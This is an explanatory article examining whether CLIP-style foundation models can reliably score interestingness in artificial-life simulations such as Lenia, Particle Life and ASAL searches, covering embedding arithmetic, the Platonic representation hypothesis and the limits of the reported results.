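# Whether foundation-model interestingness judgments work in domains absent from pretraining

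## What is being judged, and what counts as an unfamiliar domain?

The field of artificial life studies living systems by building artificial ones, mostly computer simulations in which many simple parts interact. Lifelike patterns sometimes appear in these simulations, but *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of possible behaviour as "vast and difficult to anticipate". Researchers therefore write programs that look for the patterns by varying the rules or the starting state, running the simulation, keeping some of the results and building on those. They call such a search open-ended if it has no fixed goal and can in principle go on finding interesting things forever.

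Since about 2023, some of these programs have used a foundation model to choose what to keep. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, usually from the web, and then reused for many tasks. An interestingness judgment is the model's score or verdict on whether a result is worth keeping. Relying on these judgments is a concern because the model learned what is interesting from human pictures and writing, while the search is meant to find things that nobody has yet drawn or described.

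### Why a search needs a judge

Producing something new is easy. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) describes a moderately complex version of the Lenia simulation in which 105 numbers fix the rule and another 24,000 fix the starting pattern. Nearly every random setting of those numbers has never been run before and isn't worth running. Left to itself, evolution in Lenia tends towards patterns that "explode or evaporate quickly", according to *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (Faldor and Cully, 2024). *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Papadopoulos, Doat and colleagues, 2024) reports that gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid intact, are "extremely uncommon" under random search.

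Rewarding novelty alone does not help much, because noise is always new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the example of a television showing static, where every frame differs from the last but a viewer soon learns all there is to learn. They define a system as open-ended for a given observer if, however much the observer has learned by some moment, less predictable results still lie ahead, and if seeing more of the history makes later results easier to predict. Static fails the first condition once the viewer has grasped that it is static. A set that jumps between unrelated channels fails the second, because seeing the old channels does not help the viewer predict the next.

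For a long time, people judged which patterns were interesting. Chan's software threw out patterns that died or filled the grid, and Chan then picked among the rest for "novelty, visual appeal, or prospects for further study". This works, but it is slow. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) argued that relying on human judgment was holding the field back.

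The alternative was to use a formula, which has a poor record. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-Lenia*, tried to evolve moving creatures in ordinary Lenia by rewarding the distance that a pattern's centre of mass travelled, but the search found only exploding patterns. Even the classifications that experts use can lack a positive definition of "interesting". Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, complains that the physicist Stephen Wolfram's scheme for classifying cellular automata defines the interesting rules only as those in which no known kind of dull behaviour occurs.

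### What a foundation model adds

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed a way to judge interestingness without a formula. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on enough of that writing should already have a usable notion of interest. OMNI uses that notion to select practice tasks for a learning agent. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, applied the idea to images. Their method, ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), renders a simulation as images and scores them with a foundation model. They chose this because earlier measures of complexity and "interestingness" almost always missed what people meant by those words, whereas large vision models often represent images in ways that resemble human perception.

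The scores come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to images or texts so that similar inputs get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If a model used only two numbers, a photograph of a jellyfish might get (3, 4), the caption "a jellyfish" (4, 3), and the caption "a parking meter" (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5, so the photograph scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 with the right caption and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 with the wrong one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

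CLIP, the model behind most of ASAL's results, is a vision-language model, meaning a foundation model that handles both images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. At every step the model received a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training pushed up the cosine between each image and its own text, and pushed down the cosine between that image and the other 32,767 texts. That is the whole lesson. (Other vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini and Gemma, answer in words, so a researcher can simply ask them which picture is more interesting.)

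CLIP's training rewards the model for telling apart pictures that people describe differently, and gives it little reason to separate pictures that people would describe in the same words. It does not train the model to judge interest. When a search programme treats distance between embeddings as a sign that something worthwhile has happened, its designers have added that assumption themselves. The assumption is at least reasonable in a domain full of things people have captioned, but it is harder to justify in a domain where they have not.

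### The simulations in question

A substrate is a family of simulations that share a form but differ in their rules or starting states. A handful of substrates recur in this research. Several are cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell updates based on the cells around it.

The best-known cellular automaton is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The shorthand for this is B3/S23, for birth on 3 and survival on 2 or 3. A cell can have zero to eight live neighbours, so a rule of this form consists of nine yes-or-no choices about birth and nine about survival. That makes 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, Life-like rules, few enough for a computer to try every one.

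Lenia replaces the on-off cells with numbers between 0 and 1 and the abrupt steps with gradual ones. At each step the program takes a weighted sum of the activity in a ring around each cell, passes it through a growth function that is positive near some preferred value and negative far from it, adds a small fraction of the outcome to the cell, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. In symbols,

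A(t + dt) = [A(t) + dt · G(K ∗ A(t))], clipped to between 0 and 1,

where A is the grid, K the ring of weights and G the growth function. Researchers mostly want solitons, compact patterns that hold together and often move. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, catalogued more than 400 species of them in 18 families and noted their resemblance to microscopic organisms.

Flow-Lenia adds conservation of mass to Lenia. It treats the numbers on the grid as amounts of matter and moves the matter around without creating or destroying any, so a pattern can't vanish or grow without limit. Plantec and colleagues ran both systems on the same randomly drawn settings. Most of the Flow-Lenia runs produced compact patterns, while ordinary Lenia seldom did.

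Two further substrates do not use a grid. Boids simulates a flock of bird-like objects, each of which steers according to the positions and velocities of its near neighbours. In Kumar and colleagues' version, 128 of these objects share one small neural network that controls their steering. Particle Life scatters thousands of coloured particles on a plane and uses a table to set how strongly each colour attracts or repels each other colour. The table need not be symmetric, so green particles can be attracted to yellow ones while yellow particles are repelled by green ones. This breaks Newton's third law and makes the pictures lively.

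Finally, neural cellular automata use a neural network as the update rule for each cell. They can produce a wider variety of behaviour than any of the others. The numbers in their cells mean nothing to a human reader, so the researcher also has to choose how to turn them into colours, or include that choice in the search.

### Three ways to be absent from the training data

A domain is unfamiliar if its appearance, concepts or rules are rare in or missing from the model's training data. It can be unfamiliar in one of these ways without the others.

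A domain can be unfamiliar in appearance alone. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was 88 per cent accurate on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, which was worse than a very simple classifier working from raw pixels. Digits are a familiar subject, and CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, but a search of its training data found almost no images like MNIST's. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the old problem of brittle generalisation, and they called the hope that a large enough dataset will make everything familiar "a naive assumption".

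An image can look familiar even when the concepts needed to describe it are missing from pretraining. A Lenia soliton may resemble a cell under a microscope, so its embedding will be close to those of familiar images. But a specialist might want to say that it belongs to a family whose members can bounce off one another and survive, and the vocabulary for such descriptions barely exists outside a few papers. A search that starts from a written prompt is limited to what the prompt can express. A search that compares images with each other doesn't need a name for the pattern, though it still relies on visual distinctions that the model learned from captioned pictures.

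A domain can also look familiar while its rules are unfamiliar. HighLife, written B36/S23, differs from the Game of Life by one extra condition for birth, and a single frame of either shows similar black and white cells on a grid. Yet HighLife contains a small pattern that copies itself, and whether a pattern does so depends on how the world behaves over time. Hobbyists have described HighLife at length, but they cannot have described more than a small fraction of the 262,144 rules of this kind. For the rest, a model's pretraining data covers how the worlds look but not how they behave.

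By these tests, the usual substrates are only partly absent from pretraining. The Game of Life has been in print since 1970, and its pictures are all over the web. Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's images with 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of its more heavily searched articles, so the images almost certainly include Conway's game. Lenia's first pictures came out more than two years before CLIP. Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, call Lenia one of the most popular models in artificial life because of its beautiful patterns, and they have put an interactive map of it online that could enter newer models' training data. Flow-Lenia came out after CLIP, but its creatures look much like Lenia's, and Boids was designed to look like birds.

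A failure in Lenia would be more informative than a success. Lenia's patterns resemble microbes and enthusiasts post pictures of them, so a model's success at judging them is little evidence that it would succeed in a domain without such resemblances or pictures. If its judgments fail even with these advantages, there is not much reason to expect better elsewhere.

### What would count as success

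A model's judgment can succeed by matching people's. Researchers can test this by showing the same results to people who have not seen the model's scores and checking whether they prefer the results it scored highly. This is the natural test when the search is meant to please or inform a human audience, and Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important class of observer. They also stress that the judgment depends on the observer. A mouse could not understand a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn from them, and an alien that mastered aerospace long ago would find nothing new in them.

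In unfamiliar domains, though, agreement between human judges and the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges grew up with the same animals, textures and pictures that fill the training data. If the judges and the model both favour whatever looks most like a jellyfish, their agreement shows only that they share a preference for familiar forms.

The other way for a judgment to succeed is to track a property that the system has regardless of who observes it. Some of these properties are easy to measure. To decide whether a Lenia run has produced a soliton, Cvjetko and colleagues let it continue for 5,000 steps without interference and check that the total mass is above zero and below a tenth of what the grid can hold. They inspected many of the runs that passed and found no false positives. Eppstein sorts Life-like rules by whether some pattern can escape any box drawn around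 it and whether some pattern can die out completely. Rules that meet both conditions are likely to have travelling patterns. Self-replication is harder to measure. In the strictest test in Yin's *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026), the program places a pattern on an otherwise empty grid, confirms that it copies itself, and then deletes single cells to see whether the copying stops.

Measures like these can also correct expert opinion. Hudcová and colleagues sorted Lenia worlds automatically by whether their patterns settle into a loop or come to rest around a fixed centre, and found that the runs that did neither usually had moving solitons. The method revealed new families of solitons at settings where, they write, specialists had not believed any existed.

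This second standard still depends partly on human taste, since somebody has to decide that self-replication matters and, say, the number of straight edges does not. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about evolution, calling for measures that assume as little as possible about the system under study. Somebody also has to choose a definition of self-replication. Yin uses three, and the number of self-replicating rules depends on which one applies. But once the property and its definition are settled, the answer no longer depends on what the pattern looks like, and the influence of appearance is what is in doubt here.

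The two standards can conflict. Every human rater might choose a beautiful Lenia pattern that is motionless and does nothing, while a rule whose frames look like television static might contain a replicator.

Which standard matters more depends on what the search is for, and artificial life has an unusually clear statement of purpose. In *Artificial Life*, the essay that set out the field's programme, Langton starts from a problem in biology. All known life is on Earth and shares a common descent, so biologists have only one example and can't tell which features all life must have and which are accidents of Earth's history. They need more examples, and since extraterrestrial life is unlikely to be found soon, Langton proposed creating them. The field would study "life-as-it-could-be" as well as life as we know it.

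A judge that favours resemblance to earthly organisms undermines that plan by filling the collection with close variants of the one example of life that biology already has. A feature that appears in all of them may be there only because the judge rejected everything without it. Human agreement cannot reveal this problem, for the reason already given, but a measurement made without the model sometimes can.

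Kumar and colleagues open by quoting Langton's aim, yet they choose a stand-in for a human observer. They defend this choice by arguing that our universe produced complex and interesting things, so it can guide even people who do not understand how that happened, and that large models may be converging on a shared representation of its statistics. This is a fair argument for simulations that resemble the natural world, but it gives no particular reason to trust the model's score on other simulations.

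## How does a model trained on web images score a simulation?

ASAL's foundation model receives still images of a simulation, one at a time, and turns each into an embedding. It never receives the simulation's rules. ASAL calculates the score from the embeddings, so the score depends on where a network trained on captioned web images places the simulation's images in embedding space.

### From parameters to a score

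Kumar and colleagues describe each simulation by a list of parameters, θ. In Particle Life the list includes the table of attractions between colours. In Boids it holds the weights of the network that steers the flock, and in their version of Lenia it holds 45 numbers for the rule and 3,072 for the starting pattern. One round of the search goes like this:

1. The program chooses a value of θ.
2. It sets up a starting state and applies the update rule many times: 256 steps for Lenia, 1,000 for Boids and Particle Life, 2,048 for Life-like rules.
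3. It renders the state as an image, either at the end or at several points along the way.
4. CLIP converts each image into an embedding.
5. A formula converts the embeddings into a score.
6. A search algorithm uses the score to choose the next θ.

Only step 4 uses CLIP. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so processing more frames of Lenia doesn't change how it represents them.

The search method varies with the substrate. To match a text prompt in Lenia, Boids or Particle Life, Kumar and colleagues used an evolutionary method called Sep-CMA-ES. It draws 16 candidates from a distribution of plausible settings, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the better ones, and repeats this 10,000 times. Neural cellular automata can be searched more directly, because a program can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the score and then make the changes that improve it. For the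 Life-like rules, Kumar and colleagues ran every rule from 256 random starting grids, about 67 million runs in total.

### The three objectives

The formula in step 5 depends on what the researcher is looking for. Below, sim(a, b) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a and b.

A researcher who can describe the target writes a prompt, such as "a caterpillar". The program then looks for

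the θ that **maximises** the average of sim(frame at step T, prompt for step T), taken over every step T that has a prompt.

Often a single prompt describes the last frame, but a list of prompts can describe a history, such as "one cell" followed by "two cells".

A researcher who wants a world that keeps changing, without saying how, uses the open-endedness score. The program looks for

the θ that **minimises** the average, over steps T, of the highest sim(frame at T, frame at T′) for any earlier step T′.

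Each frame is scored by its similarity to the earlier frame it most resembles, so a lower score means more novelty. Kumar and colleagues also tried measuring how widely the frames spread out overall, but comparing each frame with its closest earlier match worked better in preliminary trials.

The remaining objective is illumination, which searches for a whole collection of simulations that differ from one another. The program looks for

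the set of θs that **minimises** the average, over simulations in the set, of the highest sim(frame from θ, frame from θ′) for any other member θ′.

Here too, a lower value means more diversity. In practice, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of 8,192 simulations. In each round it picks 32, copies them with slightly altered parameters, and adds the copies to the population. Then it removes 32 simulations one at a time, each time taking the one with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours. Over 100,000 rounds, crowded regions of embedding space thin out and the population spreads into emptier ones.

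### A worked example of the open-endedness score

In a simplified example, each frame's embedding has only two numbers, so the frame can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, and only the arrow's angle matters. The example has three simulations of five frames each. The first frame has no earlier frames, so the score is an average over the other four.

| Angles of the five frames | Highest similarity to an earlier frame (frames 2 to 5) | Open-endedness score (lower = more novel) |
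|---|---|---|
| 0°, 40°, 80°, 120°, 160° | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0°, 80°, 0°, 80°, 0° | 0.17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.79 |
| 0°, 1°, 2°, 3°, 4° | 0.9998 each time | 0.9998 |

In the top row, each frame lies 40 degrees from the one before it and further from all the others, and the cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77. The simulation in the middle row makes one large jump and then only repeats itself, but it scores almost as well because the run is so short. Kumar and colleagues scored the Life-like rules on 32 frames per run, and at that length the same alternation would score 0.97. A simulation that kept turning 40 degrees into new directions would stay at 0.77. It would run out of new directions on a flat page after nine frames, but an embedding with hundreds of numbers has room for many more.

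The formula rewards novelty but has no term for learnability, so it penalizes only one of the two televisions that Hughes and colleagues rule out, the one showing static. CLIP probably gives all frames of static similar embeddings, so static should score close to 1. But five unrelated channels would score 0 if their embeddings were at right angles to one another, and that is better than any row in the table.

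### Changes that leave the score alone

A change in the simulation affects the score only if it changes the embedding of a rendered frame, so much can happen in the simulation without affecting the score.

The score misses some changes because they happen between frames. If 32 frames are evenly spaced over a run of 2,048 steps, there is one every 64 steps, so a pattern that pulses every two, four or eight steps would look frozen. The rendering hides other changes. If the renderer leaves out some of the numbers a cell holds, changes in those numbers don't affect the score until they alter a visible colour.

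The score also doesn't measure cause and effect. Kumar and colleagues found a neural cellular automaton whose frames match "one cell" and then "two cells", and they conclude that its rule "inherently enables self-replication". They may be right, but the formula would give the same score to a world in which the second cell formed by itself in an empty corner, since it uses only two pictures and two captions.

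CLIP can give similar embeddings to images that people easily tell apart. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark of these "CLIP-blind pairs", whose differences include orientation, number, position and whether some feature is present. One CLIP model averaged 12.6 per cent on the benchmark. The pairs were chosen because CLIP confuses them, so the score doesn't measure how often it confuses ordinary images. These kinds of difference are still worrying for artificial life, where a discovery may consist entirely of the number of copies and their arrangement.

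Conversely, unimportant changes sometimes move the embedding a long way. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes a video of a cup in which camera angle and sunshine dominate the overall similarity between frames, while the position of the handle counts for much less. A simulation that kept changing colour scheme might likewise get a low score, suggesting novelty, even if its patterns did nothing new.

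### Scoring without words

Only prompt matching needs CLIP's text encoder; the open-endedness score and illumination use image embeddings alone. This is the best reason to hope that ASAL could find something unfamiliar, because a creature with no name can still be far from everything else in embedding space.

Distances are still measured in CLIP's embedding, however, and CLIP's text training affects that embedding even when the search uses no text. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) finds that CLIP rates loosely related categories of objects as more similar than DINOv2, an image-only model, does. The suggested reason is that words for dogs and for household objects often occur in the same sentence, even though a dog and a sofa are not similar in shape.

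Kumar and colleagues tried DINOv2, the obvious alternative, for illumination. It has no text encoder, so it can't be used with prompts. It learns from images without captions by training one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, when the two receive different crops of the same photograph. People still influence what it learns, even without captions, because they chose what to photograph.

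Embeddings from different models capture different things well. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes DINOv2 as strong on differences between categories and weak on the attributes that captions name. Only three of 15 attributes passed the paper's test for use with DINOv2: whether a thing is alive, its real size, and whether one could move through it. The paper also finds that CLIP's text embeddings are weak on brightness and fine visual detail, which captions rarely mention.

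Two embeddings can agree on large differences but not on small ones. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measures how far artificially altered images lie from real ones, using CLIP and DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Both models ranked the same two of six methods last by a wide margin. At the top, CLIP ranked OpenAI's method above Qwen's, while DINOv3 reversed that order. A search that keeps only its best-scoring results mostly compares high-scoring candidates, where the choice of embedding matters more.

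### How far embeddings match human perception

For photographs of ordinary things, distance in embedding space is a moderately good proxy for how different two images look to people. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compares embedding distances with distances taken from human data, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. All the trained models correlated positively with the human data on all three image sets, with values from 0.23 to 0.91. The small version of DINOv2 reached 0.52 on the largest set, which has 3,400 pairs. Squaring that gives about 0.27, so the embedding accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the human ranking.

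Photographs of ordinary things are the easy case for vision models. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that images containing the same shape often did not have similar CLIP or DINO embeddings. The embeddings did hold some shape information, because training a small extra network to extract it usually improved the matching, though accuracy remained well below that of humans. The task itself isn't especially hard, since networks trained only on shape matching were almost perfect on flat shapes. According to the paper, a likely explanation is that the large models were trained on many real three-dimensional scenes and far fewer simple, abstract two-dimensional shapes. Most pictures of artificial life consist of such shapes.

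*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for another kind of abstract figure. A version of CLIP matched 71.1 per cent of people's votes on which images were more alike, but it had additional training on KILOGRAM, a collection of tangrams, which are silhouettes made from a few geometric pieces. ASAL uses CLIP with no extra training on its substrates.

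People also notice a kind of similarity that these models mostly miss. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Visual Similarity* that measures such as CLIP's rate images as similar when they share colours, shapes or types of object. People will also group pictures of quite different things if each shows its subject changing over time. Two Lenia species that look nothing alike but divide in the same way are similar in this sense, but an illumination search would probably treat them as unrelated.

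Human judgments of similarity also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) uses a task in which people pick the odd one out of three images, given a fourth as context, and finds that a model predicts their choices better when it takes the context into account. The cosine similarity between two frames stays the same regardless of what other images are shown. A biologist who has just looked at a hundred round cells will notice a square one, but ASAL's score will reflect the difference only if the model already embeds square and round cells far enough apart.

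### Rare concepts

More direct evidence exists on how prompt matching changes as a subject becomes less familiar. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, they counted only cases where the concept appeared in both the image and its caption. They then tested how well the models recognised each concept.

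CLIP models' accuracy at recognizing a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times it appeared in the training data. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by ten points, the next ten points would take 10,000 examples, and the ten after that 100,000. The pattern held for every CLIP model and dataset tested, including a dataset made entirely of synthetic images and captions. More than two-thirds of the concepts barely appeared in the training data. On a new test made from 290 of the rarest, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

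One of their controls separates how rare a concept is from how unfamiliar its images look. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million, and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, although the logarithmic trend remained. On that trend, removing a quarter of the data would lower accuracy only slightly, so most of the drop probably came from the test images looking less familiar. The same problem arises when CLIP compares the prompt "a caterpillar" with a Particle Life frame, because caterpillars are common in the training data but caterpillars made of coloured dots are not.

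These results are from 2024 and concern the CLIP models of that period. Udandarao and colleagues saw that larger models were already closing the performance gap between rare concepts and ImageNet. The difficulty with abstract shapes, reported a year later, suggests that scale had not yet removed the problem for shapes. The trend Udandarao and colleagues found relates performance to the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so it is undefined for a concept that has never appeared. They also did not test comparisons between images, so their finding is only indirect evidence against the open-endedness score and illumination.

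### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Kumar and colleagues use this idea to defend their choice of judge. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by its shadows. Photographs and sentences are likewise partial records of the same world, and under the hypothesis a good enough model of either would recover the reality behind them. If this is right, a CLIP embedding reflects more than the habits of people who write captions, and the choice of model should matter less and less.

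Huh and colleagues measured convergence between two models by listing each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculating the share that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models when the language models embedded Wikipedia captions and the vision models embedded the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues offered three reasons for convergence: few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

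They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised case. A network that learns which observations occur close together in time will end up with

similarity(a, b) ≈ log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant.

The fraction is how often two observations occur together relative to chance. If frogs and ponds appeared together 20 times as often as they would by chance, their similarity would be log 20, or about 3, plus the constant. These are frequencies of events in the world, so a camera and a writer that both recorded the events without loss would lead to the same similarities.

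This argument gives little support to scores in an invented world, even if every step is correct. Its probabilities describe the world that produced the training data. Frames from a Lenia rule that nobody has run before never occurred in that world, so the formula doesn't define a correct similarity between two of them. CLIP will still return a cosine similarity, but that value is an extrapolation.

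### Replies to the hypothesis

The evidence for convergence is also disputed. Huh and colleagues noted that vision and language models scored only 0.16 out of 1, meaning fewer than two neighbours in ten coincided, and left open whether that is a lot or a little. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this agreement is mostly an effect of small collections. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, DINOv2's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

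That comparison paired language models with vision models. CLIP's text and image halves were trained together, so the result does not directly apply to ASAL's prompts. Pairs of models of the same kind, including DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP, kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections, at 0.35 to 0.62. Even so, about half the neighbours differed, and the pictures were ordinary web images.

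Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measurements can make larger models look more alike merely because their embeddings are longer and because researchers compare more layers and report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items to remove any real correspondence, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only the similarity above the shuffled results. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure vanished. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. After the correction, different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched.

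*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly disagrees with Gröger and colleagues. It compares the shortest network of links that joins all the items under each model, and finds that such large-scale relations also converge. It agrees with them about distances, finding weaker convergence the more closely two models' distances were required to match.

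The distinction matters for ASAL because its formulas average similarity values. Two models might always pick the same earlier frame as the nearest, but one might give it a similarity of 0.7 and the other 0.9. If that gap varied from one simulation to the next, the models would rank the simulations differently while agreeing on every neighbour. Both studies mainly compared vision models with language models, so it is unclear how often this would happen between two vision models.

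Another objection is that models may be alike because people build them alike. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) attributes the evidence for convergence to a common training recipe, in which networks passively observe data and reduce their average error. It suggests that networks trained by intervening in the world might not converge in the same way. Consistent with this view, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but high similarity clearly need not come from knowledge of the world.

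*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers the strongest defence so far, a theorem about networks that learn to give matching embeddings to two views of the same thing. The paper proves that such networks, trained separately on pictures, text or any other medium, will learn the same embedding up to a rotation, provided that the training pairs in each medium link the same states of the world and that training finds the ideal solution. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so networks that met these conditions would give identical ASAL scores.

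DINOv2 does not meet the theorem's conditions. Balestriero and LeCun classify it among models with "bad views", because two crops of one photograph share lighting and viewpoint as well as a subject, and the network can use part of its embedding to encode the lighting and viewpoint. Their own text model, which learned from different descriptions of the same scene, shared more neighbours with DINOv2 (0.184) than a language model 660 times its size did (0.154). That supports the theory, although 0.184 is still far from 1. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of world states that the training data covers, and a newly invented simulation falls outside that set.

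*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 models, many of which predict the behaviour of atoms. On materials like those in the training data, good models had similar embeddings and poor ones differed, much as Huh and colleagues would expect. On molecules very unlike the training data, nearly all the models produced embeddings that held little information, and these were nearly the same from model to model because the models had lost the same information.

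The result is about atoms rather than images, and CLIP may behave differently when it embeds Lenia. But it weakens the otherwise sensible check of scoring a simulation with a second model to see whether the score holds. If CLIP and DINOv2 both place two simulations close together, the simulations may be alike, or both embeddings may lack the information that distinguishes them.

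## What did model-guided searches of artificial life find?

Kumar and colleagues ran ASAL on five substrates. They report simulations that match written descriptions, cellular automata that score better than the Game of Life, and large collections of Lenia and Boids patterns, including "previously unseen" lifeforms. Their evidence that these results are new and interesting is mostly CLIP's own scores and the team's impressions of the images.

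### Simulations made to order

In the simplest experiments, a person wrote a description and ASAL searched for a simulation whose last frame matched it. Sakana AI, where three of the paper's authors work, lists prompts such as "a self-replicating pattern" for Lenia, "collective intelligence" and "a Fibonacci spiral in nature" for Boids, and "cell division" and "a diverse ecosystem of cells" for Particle Life. Kumar and colleagues write that the search works well "from a qualitative perspective", meaning the final images look right to them. They attribute failures mostly to the substrate being unable to form the shape, rather than to the search algorithm.

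These prompt searches can test whether CLIP recognises a familiar thing made of unfamiliar material. They can't show much about novelty or interest, because both come from whoever writes the prompt. A simulated flock may never have formed a Fibonacci spiral before, but the person writing the prompt specified that shape. In ASAL++, a follow-up described in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second model proposes the targets.

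Some of the prompts describe behavior that CLIP could not verify, because it received only a single still from the end of each run. A still can't show a pattern copying itself, so the best score for "a self-replicating pattern" goes to the frame that looks most like images that people caption with such words. That frame could show a row of similar blobs, even if no blob produced another.

*Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system, which used CLIP to steer a swarm of particles towards a prompt. Ten participants compared the CLIP-guided swarms with swarms tuned by hand. They rated the CLIP-guided swarms higher and preferred them more often for all three test prompts ("Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye"). When participants rewrote their prompts over three rounds, CLIP's score and their satisfaction rose together.

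People do accept some of the CLIP-guided particle swarms as jellyfish. But jellyfish, galaxies and eyes are all heavily photographed. Adjusting a swarm's parameters by hand is also hard, so manual tuning was a weak baseline. The study did not test whether any of the swarms was new.

### One cell, then two

Kumar and colleagues searched neural cellular automata using lists of prompts, applied at evenly spaced moments in the run. The best-known result came from the prompt "one cell" followed by "two cells", after a search that adjusted the update rule slightly over up to a million rounds. As the previous section explained, the score can't distinguish a cell that divides from a second cell that forms by itself.

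The paper gives evidence that the rule also works from a different starting state. Each run begins with a circle of random size in a random place, so the rule does not depend on one particular arrangement. This does not show whether the first cell causes the second. Deleting the first cell partway through the run and checking whether the second still appeared would help settle that.

It isn't very surprising that a neural cellular automaton can grow into a picture of two cells, since researchers had been training these automata to grow into chosen images since 2020. Still, the automata are much more constrained than a substrate that lets the search set every pixel of a video directly, because every cell follows the same rule and responds only to nearby cells. Kumar and colleagues describe that substrate as the most expressive imaginable, and as "useless for studying emergence". It could satisfy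 any prompt without showing how complex behaviour arises from simple rules.

The paper describes a long-term hope for a search that starts with simple cells, passes through something like the Cambrian explosion and ends with "an artificial alien civilization". Sakana AI acknowledges that the work has not achieved this, and that the search can't yet find truly fascinating worlds from text descriptions alone.

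### The caterpillar and other measurements

Particle Life normally ran with 5,000 particles in six colours. Kumar and colleagues repeated the search for "a caterpillar" with different numbers of particles, and caterpillars appeared only with at least 1,000. They connect this to the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", meaning that large collections behave in ways that their parts do not.

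Alternatively, a few hundred dots may be too few to draw a recognisable caterpillar, however they behave. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. One test would be to arrange 500 dots into a caterpillar by hand and give the picture to CLIP. If CLIP failed to recognise it, the threshold of 1,000 would reflect how many dots a recognisable picture needs, and would be little evidence about self-organisation.

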